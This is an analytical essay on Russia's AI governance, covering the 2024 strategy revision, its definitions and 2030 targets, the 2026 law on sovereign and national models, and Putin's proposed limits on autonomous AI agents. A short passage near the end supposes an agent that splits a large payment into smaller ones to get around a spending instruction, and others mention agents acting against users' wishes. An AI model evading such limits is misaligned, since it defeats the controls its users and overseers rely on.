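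Some supporters thought the code could lead to legislation. At the signing, Ruslan Ibragimov, a legal researcher at HSE University, predicted that its provisions would become part of technical standards and laws. Senator Irina Rukavishnikova said in September 2024 that the growing number of signatories was making its norms universal and that they might become the basis for federal laws. These predictions were first tested in 2026. A draft law published in March covered the rights of individuals and the duties of those who develop and deploy AI, but after heavy criticism of its quality, lawmakers replaced it with a much narrower one. Kuteynikov and Popovets conclude that the law Putin signed in July does less to manage the risks of AI than to support and control the companies that build large models.

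## The 2024 revision of the strategy

Decree 124, which Putin signed on 15 February 2024, amended the 2019 strategy without replacing it. It inserted new paragraphs after the existing ones, so the main passages on trusted AI and its regulation now have numbers such as 51(9) and 51(10). It also added definitions and set numerical targets for goals that had been vague.

### Generative AI and sanctions

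Putin announced the new edition of the strategy in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Interfax, he said the technology's rapid growth called for substantial amendments, and he put research on generative AI and large language models first. Generative AI produces text, images or video on request. Paragraph 5 of the Russian text of the 2019 strategy included computer vision, speech and language processing in its list of AI technologies, but not generative AI.

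Large models need a lot of computing power, and Russia was short of it. In the same speech, Putin asked the government, the AI Alliance and the Russian Academy of Sciences to find a way to give scientists access to the country's supercomputers.

The other reason for the revision was sanctions. According to TASS, the decree cites "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" and other market changes in 2022 and 2023. ("Unfriendly" is Russia's official label for states that have sanctioned it.) The resulting problems, according to the decree, include too little data-processing capacity, too few domestic AI products, and a lack of skilled staff and innovative research.

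The 2019 strategy was much more confident. Paragraphs 13 and 14 listed Russia's advantages, including first places at school and student olympiads, a top-ten rank for papers in physics, mathematics and chemistry, and good mobile internet. Abroad, it identified a few dominant companies as the obstacle. The 2024 revision blamed foreign governments, which it accused of restricting access to AI to compete unfairly. This changes what sovereignty requires, because a country can answer a dominant company by making a better product, but under a chip embargo it has to make its own chips, find another supplier or go without.

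Sanctions explain the hardware problem well but the other problems less well. Werner (2024), in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*, a summary for the auditing firm BABL AI, also lists low adoption by government, poor data and legal barriers to deployment among the challenges named in the decree. Russia could have had all of these without sanctions. The 2019 strategy already included goals to improve data and train more specialists.

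The 2024 revision responds mostly with support for industry. The measures Werner lists include help for domestic makers of electronics and telecoms equipment, more demand for cloud computing, and cheaper computing for researchers, students and start-ups. Russia is also to have its own repositories for data and AI products, presumably so that developers depend less on foreign sites. Technological sovereignty and support for competition remain among the strategy's principles, and the strategy keeps the goal of developing open-source libraries.

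Gokhberg and colleagues summarise the key tasks of the update as more computing capacity, advanced AI products and stronger research teams, all meant to speed up adoption in the economy and government. They also mention deepfakes, mass collection of users' data and the lack of any objective guarantee that large models work correctly, and they add that developers often release more powerful models without assessing the risks. So Russian policy researchers knew these problems well by then. Of the challenges that Werner lists from the decree, only cybersecurity threats and perhaps poor data concern harm from AI, while the rest are reasons why Russia has too little AI.

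### Who has to act on the revision

According to Werner, federal agencies must follow the strategy when they write plans for their sectors, while regional and local governments are advised to do so. State companies are to include AI in their own strategies. As in 2019, the strategy places no direct duty on private developers outside these plans.

The decree also set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for adding AI to a national programme on the data economy. This programme, now a national project running to 2030, replaced the "Digital Economy" programme, which funded AI until 2024.

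Industry again helped with the drafting. Osadchuk (2025) reports in *On the Main Trends for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies as a Research Tool* that the Digital Economy organisation's working group on AI took an active part in updating the strategy in 2023. The organisation is a non-profit body that represents business in the management of the national programme, and the working group has members from companies, universities and federal agencies. Osadchuk works for the organisation, so his is an insider's account.

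### The new definitions

DataGuidance lists "dataset", "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model" and "strong artificial intelligence" among the definitions in the decree. The 2019 strategy had already defined a dataset, and it had described strong AI in paragraph 9 without including it in its list of terms.

The drafters also changed the definition of AI. The 2019 definition required results "at least" comparable to those of human intellectual work. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Avetisyan (2024), who directs the Institute for System Programming at the Academy of Sciences, gives the new version in English as results "close or even superior to" what a human would get. The change in scope is small, since the 2019 wording already covered programs that outperform people, but the drafters now thought such programs worth naming. Avetisyan's version also leaves out self-learning,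 which the 2019 definition gave as an example of what AI can do.

The definitions of large models are more specific:

| Term | Meaning, as Osadchuk explains it |
|---|---|
| Large foundation model | Has at least 1 billion parameters and performs many different tasks |
| Large language model | Interprets and creates text |
| Large generative model | Interprets and creates several kinds of data, such as text, images and video |

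A parameter is a number inside the model that training adjusts. A threshold of 1 billion parameters is easy to check, which is useful in a rule, but it was low even in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could barely keep a story consistent for a page. Size is also a rough guide to danger at best, because a small model that controls a chemical plant can do more damage than a huge one that writes advertisements.

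The 2024 revision defines a large generative model by what it can read and produce. This definition fits Sber's GigaChat, which writes text and generates images. It fits less well with an AI agent that pays a hospital's suppliers, because the risk comes from what the agent may do with its output. An agent and a chatbot built on the same model would fall into the same category.

### Strong AI remains a goal

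According to Osadchuk, the revised strategy provides for creating conditions for developing strong AI, so it keeps the 2019 ambition. He describes strong AI as a hypothetical system that would understand, learn and apply knowledge in very different fields, solve any task a person can solve and adapt to new conditions by itself. Paragraph 9 of the 2019 text referred to "various" tasks, a much weaker requirement than "any".

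In an article from early 2025, Osadchuk still called strong AI an unattainable ideal. He expected it to transfer knowledge between fields, suggest hypotheses, model social change and help researchers weigh ethical arguments. He mentioned no dangers in his discussion of strong AI. The article is about research tools, so this omission is weak evidence about the strategy, but it is a fair example of how people close to the drafting present the subject.

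Officials and researchers also use the term "strong AI" loosely. ITMO University in St Petersburg has a state-backed research centre called "Strong Artificial Intelligence in Industry". According to Osadchuk, its projects include software that counts windows and advertisements on buildings, and generative models that make calculations about underground reservoirs roughly ten times faster. Under the 2019 strategy these would count as weak AI, since each does a narrow job. The ethics code puts the use of strong AI under state control, but if the term can also cover narrow tools like these, an official would have trouble knowing when that control should begin.

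### Trusted AI

The revision also defines "trusted" AI technologies in paragraph 5, as quoted in Zharova's *Legal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence in Ensuring National Security* (2025). Trusted technologies meet standards of *bezopasnost* (safety or security), and their developers have taken account of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics. Their use must rule out the possibility of harming a person, violating fundamental rights, or damaging the interests of society and the state.

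The 2019 principle called for preventing and minimising the risk of negative consequences. Read literally, the new definition requires trusted AI to exclude harm altogether, which no product can do. A model that reads X-rays, for example, will eventually miss a tumour, as radiologists do. In practice, officials will have to treat AI as trusted once it passes some agreed test, so the definition's effect will depend almost entirely on what that test requires.

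A system that its operators cannot stop would clearly fail the definition, because nobody could rule out harm from it. This makes the definition broader than the ban in clause 2.4 of the ethics code, which concerns systems capable of purposefully harming people. But the definition describes a result, not how to achieve it. It also puts the interests of the state alongside people's lives and rights, so a chatbot that gives embarrassing answers about government policy might fail to qualify, depending on who judges it.

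The duty to use trusted AI is narrower than the definition of trusted AI. Under paragraph 51(10), developers must meet the *information security* requirements for trusted technologies in fields where AI could damage national security. The decree also calls for a list of the fields in which AI could harm Russia's security. Werner describes the rule as making trusted AI mandatory "where risks exist", which is too broad because the rule is triggered by a risk to the state.

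If officials put health care on the list, the developer of the hospital's drug-ordering AI agent would have to protect it against intruders. If they left health care off because a wrong dose harms one patient and not the country, the paragraph would require nothing of the developer. Even if health care were listed, the required protection would be mainly against hackers, although a wrong dose might come from an ordinary error in the model.

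This is a kind of risk-based regulation, since stricter requirements apply where more is at stake. The 2020 concept had also tied restrictions to risk, but mostly to a high risk to life and health. Both approaches classify AI by where people use it, which works for a program with one job but less well for a general-purpose model. The same model can write a school essay and help run a power station, and it might cause harm through abilities that nobody associated with either field.

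### Checks and standards

Paragraph 51(11) sets out what the legal system for AI should include. Zharova picks out information security requirements for AI, a system for assessing whether AI complies with Russian law, and a mechanism for assessing the risk that AI will violate ethical norms when organisations introduce it in the economy and social services.

Conformity assessment, the last of these, could matter most for safety. It means checking a product against set requirements, often before it goes on sale. The 2020 concept allowed mandatory certification only in exceptional cases, and certification under the ethics code is voluntary. The passage in the revision moves towards regular checks but doesn't specify which products must undergo them or what happens to a product that fails.

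The missing detail belongs naturally in standards. Zharova counted 61 Russian standards on AI at the end of February 2025, 32 of them from 2022. More than half therefore predate the 2024 revision and could not have been written to fit its definition of trusted AI.

A newer standard, GOST R 71476-2024, divides the life of an AI system into stages, from the initial idea through design, testing and operation to re-evaluation and retirement. It also describes what transparency can cover, including a system's goals, limitations, data sources and level of automation. Russia adapted it from a standard of the International Organization for Standardization, borrowing foreign definitions despite its push for technological sovereignty. The standard defines concepts and terms, so it can help a developer and an inspector agree on what "monitoring" means, but it does not specify how much monitoring is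 enough.

Some technical work is also under way. Avetisyan's institute has a research centre for trusted AI and, according to Zharova, a platform that automates the search for threats at every stage of building a machine-learning model. Osadchuk describes another of the centre's products, a "trusted version" of a platform for building systems that analyse text, images and video. It contains more than 50 models and handles over a hundred languages. The diplomatic university MGIMO uses a system developed with the institute to study international relations. "Trusted" can therefore describe both a safety method and ordinary software that the state is willing to rely on.

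### Ethical norms and the ethics code

Paragraph 51(9) sets the goal of creating "favourable" legal conditions for developing, introducing and using AI, while taking account of human rights and Russia's security. Spreading ethical norms is one means to this goal. The 2019 version similarly presented ethical rules as a stimulus for AI. Both versions aim for favourable conditions and treat protection as something to take into account while pursuing them.

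The definition of trusted AI shares several themes with the ethics code, but the drafters don't seem to have copied it from the code. Zharova looked in the code for the meaning of the definition's three principles, which are non-discrimination, objectivity and "ethicality" (*etichnost*, the decree's word for ethics as a principle), and found only non-discrimination. The code has no separate principle for either of the other two.

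The two texts differ even on non-discrimination. The decree names the principle without qualification, whereas the duty in the code covers only intentional discrimination. Software with an unintended bias might therefore satisfy the code but not qualify as trusted AI.

The strategy and the code also differ on competition. The strategy lists support for competition among its principles, while one of the code's principles, as summarized by Hogan Lovells, is that the interests of AI development "outweigh the interests of competition". The code's principle is mostly an appeal to cooperate and avoid a careless race, and a regulator worried about safety might prefer it.

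The phrase "autonomy and free will" from clause 1.2 of the code reappears in the state's draft regulation concept of August 2025 as "respect for autonomy and free will of an individual", in PLUSworld's translation. If the government adopts the draft, this principle would guide the ministries that write AI laws as well as the code's signatories.

### Zharova's reading and its limits

Zharova, a researcher at the Institute of State and Law of the Academy of Sciences, reads the revision as a document about national security. She starts from the definition of AI as a set of technological solutions. These solutions process information, which ties them to information security, the protection of people and the state from threats to information and threats that act through it. Russia's 2021 security strategy makes information security a national priority. She therefore argues that AI affects national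 security at every stage from design to retirement, and that the state manages the danger through trusted AI.

The argument explains why the passages on trusted AI refer so often to information security. But it makes every AI failure look like an information security failure, when an agent can follow its instructions badly even if its passwords, data and network are fully protected.

She is more critical of the word "ethicality". The decree makes it a condition of trusted AI, but the decree, the standards and the ethics code do not define it as a principle, so she does not accept the link between trusted AI and ethics as it stands. A developer accused of building unethical AI could reasonably ask which rule the product had broken. An official could also stretch the word to cover almost anything.

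Zharova cites another lawyer, Vasilevskaya, who considers it legally incorrect to speak of ethical rules for interaction between people and AI. Zharova partly agrees, because AI is a collection of technologies and not a moral being. She suggests that ethicality should refer to the values that developers and users form throughout a system's life. She also thinks that "socially responsible behaviour", a phrase she takes from the code, would be a better principle. It would at least place the duty on people, but "responsible" is hardly more precise than "ethical".

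Zharova's sharpest point concerns equality. The state must protect all its citizens regardless of race, religion or sex, but in security work it may want to use criteria that look discriminatory. An obvious example, though not one she gives, is a border system that singles out travellers by ethnic origin. Zharova concludes that the state will always choose national security over equality when it has to choose between them. She offers no cases to support "always", and she presents the conflict as a contradiction in the principle without proposing a limit on the state. If she is right, the non-discrimination requirement is weakest in the fields where trusted AI is mandatory.

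### The targets for 2030

The revision's targets have figures and a baseline year, unlike most of the 2019 targets. TASS reported several of them, citing the decree, and Gateway to Russia's *How AI is developing in Russia* gives the contribution to gross domestic product (GDP) and the share of sectors that are ready for AI.

| Indicator | 2022 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to GDP | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles |
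| Annual volume of services in AI development and operation | 12 billion roubles | at least 60 billion roubles |
| University graduates in AI per year | 3,000 | 15,500 |
| Citizens' trust in AI technologies | 55% | at least 80% |
| Share of economic sectors ready for AI | not given | up to 95% |

Werner adds that there are also indicators for supercomputer power, research publications, workforce skills and adoption by businesses.

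Based on the first two rows, AI's contribution to GDP would rise from about 17 roubles per rouble of AI services in 2022 to about 187 in 2030. Part of the gap could come from companies that build AI for themselves, since that work isn't sold as a service. The benefits may also arrive years after the spending. But an elevenfold rise is a lot to explain this way, and it suggests that officials calculated the two targets separately.

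### How to measure 11.2 trillion roubles

It is unclear whether the GDP figure covers one year or several. In September 2023 the office of Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko predicted additional growth of 11.2 trillion roubles "total by 2030", as quoted in TASS's *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln due to massive introduction*. That could mean a cumulative total. Gateway to Russia compares 2030 with 2022, which suggests two yearly figures.

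The difference is large. Suppose that AI's yearly contribution starts at 0.2 trillion roubles in 2022 and grows by the same factor *r* every year. If 11.2 trillion is the contribution in 2030 alone, then

0.2 × *r*⁸ = 11.2,

which gives growth of about 65% a year. If it is instead the total for 2023 to 2030, then

0.2 × (*r* + *r*² + … + *r*⁸) = 11.2,

and growth of about 44% a year is enough. In that case AI would contribute only about 3.6 trillion roubles in 2030 itself, less than a third of the headline figure.

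A 2025 forecast from HSE University's Institute for Statistical Studies and Economics of Knowledge supports the yearly reading. It puts AI's contribution at 11.6 trillion roubles in 2030 and 46.5 trillion in 2035, measured as an increase in the value added of all industries. Value added is what a business produces minus what it buys from others, and GDP is roughly its total across the economy. Russia's GDP was around 200 trillion roubles in 2024, so 11 trillion would be over 5% of that.

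Nobody can observe AI's share of this directly, because it depends on what would have happened without AI. One method is to add up how much companies say AI has earned or saved them, but this can double count gains. If AI helps a steelworks save 100 million roubles on electricity, the steelworks gains 100 million in value added, but the power company loses that revenue. The gain to GDP is mainly the fuel and other resources that the power company no longer needs.

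A second method is to compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't. This provides the missing baseline, but well-run companies probably adopt AI earlier and would have grown faster anyway. Forecasters can also model the economy with and without AI, but the result depends heavily on their assumptions. The government's prediction assumed "maximum investments over 5 years", so it seems to be this kind of scenario. Gokhberg and colleagues note that economists broadly agree on AI's effects on the whole economy, but that few studies examine how these effects arise inside individual companies.

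In May 2024 Chernyshenko put the economic effect of AI at more than 1 trillion roubles, according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*. This is well ahead of both growth paths above, even counting everything since the start of 2022. AI may have spread faster than planned, but it is at least as likely that "economic effect" is a looser measure than contribution to GDP.

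The government began collecting data for the strategy's indicators only after it had set the targets. HSE reported that Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, had announced a survey of how companies and public bodies use AI, which would start on 19 August 2024, six months after the decree. A survey can measure adoption quite well, but converting its answers into roubles of GDP still requires one of the methods above.

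### Whether any safety aim has a number

The only numerical target that comes close to measuring safety is the one for trust in AI. Trust could rise because AI has become more reliable, but also because of an advertising campaign or because people have grown used to AI. The target continues the approach of the 2019 strategy, which treated distrust as an obstacle to AI.

More trust in AI is good only if the technology is trustworthy. Zharova warns that when AI imitates human thinking, people can come to believe it understands its own decisions, so they misjudge it and use it for the wrong purposes. A nurse who trusts the hospital's drug-ordering agent less and checks each dose might be the best safeguard available, but a ministry trying to raise the national trust figure from 55% to 80% has little reason to encourage that caution.

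None of the indicators that Werner lists is a direct safety target. Such a target could be based on the number of serious accidents involving AI, a date by which every system in a listed field must have passed a conformity assessment, or how often operators manage to stop a system in drills.

The provisions on trusted AI that Zharova quotes have no deadline and don't name a ministry to carry them out. The July 2024 deadline applied to the data economy programme. Putin created a presidential commission in 2026, but the tasks TASS listed for it don't include carrying out these provisions.

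The economy ministry has a clearer duty in one small area, harm caused by AI in legal test regimes. Its order No. 752 of 26 November 2024 sets out how to form the commissions that investigate this harm, and how they examine cases and write their conclusions. The order implements the July 2024 law on those regimes.

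## The 2026 law on sovereign models and the proposed limits on AI agents

The 2024 revision called for trusted AI and for checks on whether AI complies with Russian law, but left the details to later rules. Russia's first federal law on AI, No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026, supplies few of those details. It mainly creates two categories of Russian model that can receive state support, and lets the government decide where only these models may be used. Putin said more about human control in November 2026, when he called for limits on what AI agents may do on their own, but his proposals are not yet binding.

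### From a broad bill to a narrow law

The March 2026 draft would have regulated AI across the economy. It included a ban on cross-border AI solutions, a category of "trusted models" and rules on liability for harm, according to the law firm Denuo's summary, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The presidential council on civil legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. By late June the drafters had cut the bill to 13 articles on 13 pages and shifted its focus towards supporting large Russian models, as www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported.

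The government submitted the bill to parliament on 25 June. The State Duma passed it at first reading on 7 July and, after substantial changes to the text, at second and third reading the next day, according to the legal news agency RAPSI in *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026). Putin signed it 31 days after the government submitted it. The Duma's chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework law and said deputies must return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the Duma's notice, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

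The strategy sets security requirements for trusted AI, but with "trusted models" removed, the law does not make those requirements a duty for private firms. Another federal law may still do so. *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), by the law firm Firm.One, lists the March draft among the bills still in progress and mentions the safe use of AI as one of their subjects. Denuo, however, treats the same draft as an earlier version of the law.

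### Aims and scope

According to Interfax's summary, the bill's explanatory note lists five aims: faster development of large models; technological independence; the safety of individuals, society and the state; more efficient government; and an innovative economy. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (sl.legal, 2026) condenses these into three objectives, one of which combines safety and technological independence.

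Interfax reports that the law's drafters had safety in mind when they let the government reserve "sensitive" areas, such as state information systems, for domestic models. The main safeguard in those areas is therefore the requirement that the model be Russian, which does not prevent it from making mistakes.

The law covers only large foundation models. To count as one, a program must perform intellectual tasks about as well as a person or better, serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks and have at least 1 billion parameters. GigaChat, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek all qualify. According to RAPSI, a Duma committee wanted to clarify the parameter threshold, but the Duma kept it.

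Denuo points out that this leaves out specialised systems such as computer vision and website recommendations. Software that steers a driverless truck or matches faces for the police would probably fall outside the law too, however much harm a mistake could do. The 2020 concept tied restrictions to the risk of harm, whereas the 2026 law applies according to a model's size and generality.

The law also defines AI, in terms close to the strategy's. According to Firm.One, the definition includes AI's ability to improve its own functions independently. This presumably means ordinary machine learning, in which a program becomes more accurate as it analyses more data. Even so, the definition contrasts with clause 2.9 of the ethics code, which treats recursive self-improvement as something to control.

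### The tests for sovereign and national models

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian legal entity under majority Russian control | The same |
| Who shapes the model | The developer, at every stage of the life cycle | The developer determines the essential characteristics, such as structure and adjustable parameters |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open licence, including whole foundation models |
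| Reproducibility | The developer must be able to repeat the full development cycle, including training | Not required |
| Data centres for user requests and data | In Russia, with Russian owners | The same |
| Conformity | Russian law and traditional values | The same |

"Russian control" means that the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen controls more than 50% of the votes. The citizen must not hold any other citizenship, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). Denuo notes that a foreign partner could still hold a minority stake.

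The reproducibility requirement, the most technical of the tests, means that a developer must be able to train the model again. This requires keeping the data, the code and, according to Denuo, the initial coefficients (the numbers the model starts with before training). Even then, an exact copy is hard to produce, because tiny differences in how thousands of chips carry out calculations can add up. The government will have to decide how closely the retrained model must match the original.

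This requirement could help safety as a side effect. If a model starts giving dangerous medical advice, a developer with complete records can look for the data that caused it and train a corrected version. But the records don't help an operator who needs to stop the model immediately. The drafters seem to have wanted the requirement for the sake of independence, since a country that can rebuild its models doesn't depend on anyone else for them.

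Many Russian models might not qualify as sovereign. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) argues that the law inadvertently reveals how little Russia has of its own, because almost all its major models build on foreign ones. Such models fit well in the national category. Denuo cites the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of open models that businesses now use to build their products.

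The national category is a reasonable compromise if the fear is suddenly losing access to a foreign model, because the original developer can't switch off an open model once a company has downloaded it. But the Russian company still depends on the foreign laboratory for the next version and may know little about how the laboratory trained the current one.

### The check for traditional values

Both kinds of model must pass a check that they conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law leaves the procedure to the government. Grigorenko, then deputy prime minister, said that models must fully meet this standard and that it was important to give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax.

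The law seems to refer to the official list of traditional values in a presidential decree of November 2022. The list includes patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material, but also life, dignity and human rights. Some of these values are easier to test than others. An examiner can ask a model about the Second World War and compare the answer with the official account, but it's much less clear what would count as failing on the priority of the spiritual.

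A post on the Russian technology site Linux.org.ru, *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации»* (2026), calls the requirement that models conform to moral values perhaps the law's most unusual provision, since a model is a set of numbers. Examiners would have to judge the model's answers. They can only try a sample of questions, and a user who words a question differently may get a different answer. Developers can also train a model to do well on the kinds of questions they expect examiners to ask.

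Safety testers face the same difficulties, so the government could use the procedure to test safety as well as values. Examiners who already put thousands of questions to a model could also test whether it helps someone make a poison, or whether an agent built on it stops when told to. Conformity with "Russian legislation" might justify the first test. But the law doesn't require either, and officials running the procedure would probably focus mostly on politically embarrassing answers.

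### State support, state data and copyright

*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) reports that developers of sovereign and national models can receive financial, property, guarantee and information support. They also get access to data from state information systems for training, under a procedure the government has to write. This access could be more valuable than the financial support, because Russian ministries hold tax, health and education records that no foreign competitor can buy.

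The law doesn't lift the rules on personal data. Denuo notes that these rules apply even to data in open sources, so a developer who collects public web pages still needs a legal basis for using the names and addresses in them.

The copyright exemption is narrower than some reports suggest. Article 10, as quoted in the Linux.org.ru post, lets a developer analyse protected works and briefly store them in a computer's memory, but only to train a sovereign or national model. The developer must also meet one of two conditions: it obtained its copy lawfully, or the work is publicly available and no technical barrier restricts its analysis. A company could buy a copy of a textbook and train on it, or use a newspaper's free articles, but it could not bypass a paywall. RAPSI reports that the Duma tightened the second condition in July. Before that, either public availability or the lack of technical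 barriers would have been enough.

The law doesn't provide for payment to the authors, and Denuo assumes that the use will be free. Developers of other models get no exemption, so they must use freely licensed material or negotiate with rights holders, which is close to impossible for a model trained on millions of works. This gives them a strong reason to seek one of the two statuses, though the Duma rejected an amendment that would have made the national status easier for small and medium-sized companies to get.

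According to Firm.One, these privileges create a competition problem. Building a large model already takes huge investment, computing power and data, so a few firms may well dominate the market, and the state will now support those same firms and perhaps guarantee them customers. The 2019 strategy listed support for competition among its principles. Under the new law, the antimonopoly service may have to police companies that the rest of the government is helping to grow.

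### Who decides, and from when

Under the new law, the president approves the national AI strategy, as he already did in practice. The government has most of the other powers: it coordinates federal bodies, chooses the support measures, grants the two statuses and decides where only sovereign or national models are allowed. It needs the central bank's agreement for decisions on banks and the rest of the financial market. The Ministry of Digital Development analyses the field and advises state bodies, and a draft government resolution would make it the main AI regulator, according to sl.legal.

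The law doesn't ban foreign models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko explain that restrictions can come only through the government's list of reserved cases, which may cover more than the state information systems mentioned in the explanatory note. According to a Linux.org.ru post, the list will probably include critical infrastructure. Batulin, an expert cited in the same post, worries less about the law than about the many government acts that could follow, because small companies may lack the resources to comply with them.

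The law takes effect in stages:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | General and organisational provisions |
| 1 March 2027 | The two statuses, the duties of their developers, the copyright exemption and the rules on labels |
| 1 September 2032 | End of the transition period for models already in use |

The requirement to use only domestic models won't apply until September 2032 to information systems that already use another large model on 1 March 2027, provided that the data stays in Russia. A ministry that installed a Chinese open model on its own servers in February 2027 could therefore keep it for five and a half years. This gives officials who distrust the domestic models an incentive to adopt other models before that date, which the drafters probably didn't intend.

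### What the law requires on safety and human control

Developers of sovereign and national models have three safety duties, according to Firm.One (in Russian). They must take "organisational and technical measures" to ensure the model's *bezopasnost* (safety or security). They must write operating rules that cover restrictions, conditions of use, updates and withdrawal from service. They must also document the model's main technical parameters and limitations in enough detail to assess the *bezopasnost* of using it.

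The old ambiguity between "safety" and "security" now affects a legal duty. Pepeliaev Group says that the documentation must show whether the model is "safe to use", while Denuo says that it must allow an assessment of "information security". Digital Policy Alert classifies the bill as cybersecurity regulation. Firm.One's Russian wording doesn't contain the word "information", which favours Pepeliaev Group's broader reading. Under that reading, the company behind the hospital's drug-ordering model would have to record how often the model gets a dose wrong, whereas under Denuo's it could mostly describe how it keeps intruders out.

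The operating rules come closest to addressing human control. A developer must state the conditions under which people may use the model and how to retire it. A careful developer might specify that the model must not pay suppliers without a human's approval. But the law leaves the content of the restrictions to the developer, and retiring a model in an orderly way is different from stopping one that has begun to act against its users' wishes.

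Five law firms, Denuo, Firm.One, Pepeliaev Group, SL Legal and Lidings (where Thotahewage and Tarasenko work), summarised the law for clients. None lists a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report serious accidents, admit outside inspectors or make sure that a person can stop the system. None mentions strong AI either. The firms were telling developers how to prepare, so they are unlikely to have overlooked such demanding duties.

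The three duties also apply only to developers with one of the two statuses. A Russian company that builds an equally capable model but doesn't apply for a status has no special safety duties under the law, and neither does a foreign developer. As with the ethics code, a company chooses whether to take on the obligations. But the state now offers valuable benefits in return, and it could later add safety conditions to those benefits without creating a new regime for the whole industry.

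For now it would be hard to punish a developer who neglected these duties. RAPSI reports that the law creates no new offences or penalties and relies on existing legislation. The law also allows developers of sovereign and national models to insure their liability for harm, which Firm.One lists as a support measure, whereas such insurance has been compulsory in legal test regimes since 2024. The support measures also include the opportunity to help write ethical rules for AI, so the state helps companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

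The rules on labels for AI-generated content are similarly mild. A user who makes a video with a large model has the right to label it as AI-generated but doesn't have to. Sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must provide the technical means to do so. The Duma rejected an amendment from Communist deputies that would have made labels compulsory. Honest film-makers may label their videos anyway, but the law gives a fraudster who imitates someone's voice no reason to do so.

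### The presidential commission

Putin created the presidential commission on AI by a decree of 26 February 2026, five months before he signed the law. The commission's stated purpose is to improve the effectiveness of state policy on the creation, development and introduction of AI in the economy, social services and public administration, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026).

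The commission's formal duties overlap with the government's. The commission has to align the work of federal bodies, and the July law requires the government to coordinate the same bodies on large models. The overlap probably matters less than it seems, because a deputy prime minister co-chairs the commission and can take its conclusions to the cabinet. But the law gives the government the power to reserve a field for domestic models, and a commission created by decree can't exercise that power.

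In April 2026, Putin met officials and the heads of leading technology companies at the Kremlin to discuss how to speed up the introduction of AI and build a stable technological base in Russia, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). He said competitiveness and technological independence were at stake.

The commission is well suited to discussing loss of control, since it brings together ministers, the state's main AI developer and the president's staff, and nothing in its mandate prevents it from doing so. But most of its members depend for their success on AI spreading quickly, so it will probably spend its meetings on chips, electricity and investment unless the president asks for something else.

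### The speech of 26 November 2026

Putin's speech at AI Journey is the first of these texts in which he proposed specific limits on AI that acts by itself. He said AI agents already deal with one another, enter into contracts and make payments, and so in effect become participants in social and business relations. Life.ru's *Путин на конференции по ИИ заявил о формировании агентной экономики в России* (2026) reports that he called the result an "agent economy".

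The word "participants" raises the legal question of whether a hospital, for example, must pay if its AI agent orders 10,000 syringes instead of 1,000. Under the ethics code, a person or organisation must answer for everything an AI system does, and the state's 2025 draft concept opposes treating AI as a person. Putin's proposals seem to fit this approach, because he wanted developers and services to insure their liability, rather than agents to be liable themselves.

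Putin said that Russia must clearly define which actions AI has no right to carry out without human participation, according to Life.ru's *Путин призвал установить ограничения на самостоятельные действия ИИ-агентов* (2026). Paragraph 49 of the 2019 strategy set a similar limit for the state, keeping decisions that might infringe people's rights away from AI. Putin's proposal would extend this limit to private business, and to actions as well as formal decisions.

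Much depends on what "participation" means. A customer who tells an agent in January to pay all her bills has, in a sense, participated in every payment it makes that year. A stricter rule would require her to confirm each payment, or each one above a certain sum. But if the agent asks too often, she will start to press "confirm" without looking, and her confirmation will no longer be a real check. A good list would therefore be short and focus on actions with serious consequences that are hard to undo.

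It also matters who enforces the limit. If a developer only instructs an agent not to send more than 50,000 roubles, the agent may misapply the instruction or split a larger sum into several payments. If the bank's system blocks transfers totalling more than that until the customer confirms them, the limit holds even when the agent malfunctions. The best argument for Putin's decision to let banks and platforms help draft the rules is that they run the systems that could enforce them.

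Such barriers would give some protection against loss of control, since a runaway agent can't empty an account if the bank won't carry out its instructions. They would do less against an agent that harms people through actions nobody thought to put on the list, or one that runs outside the systems of the companies that agreed to the rules. Открытые системы reports that Putin also described AI as potentially an even more powerful weapon in human hands, including in the military, but the barriers would hardly affect weapons because banks and online marketplaces don't set rules for the military.

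In the same speech, Putin presented AI as a way to overcome Russia's shortage of people and labour. Every action that needs human approval uses some of the labour he hopes to save, so the companies drafting the list will have a reasonable economic argument for keeping it short.

**Liability insurance.** Insurance for agents' mistakes would spread costs that might ruin a small developer. Insurers are used to accidents that happen independently, such as car crashes, so they can predict the number of claims each year fairly well. But thousands of agents may run on the same model, and if an update makes that model misread invoices, all of them could fail at once. An insurer would have to charge a lot for this risk, cap its payments or leave it to the state.

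Putin's fear that someone abroad could stop Russian systems by pressing a button leads directly to the July law. *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ и указал на риски "теневого" использования нейросетей в работе* (Герцен, Profil, 2026) reports that he called for protecting Russian infrastructure from outside dependence. From March 2027, when its power to list reserved cases takes effect, the government can add power stations or railways to that list without another law.

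The law does less to address his other fear, that models trained on foreign values pass them on to millions of people. A national model may be a foreign open model that a Russian company has adapted. It can't be switched off from abroad, but it still carries much of what it learned in its original training. The values check is supposed to catch this, but strict examiners may exclude many of the models the drafters created the national category for, while lenient ones would let the foreign values through.

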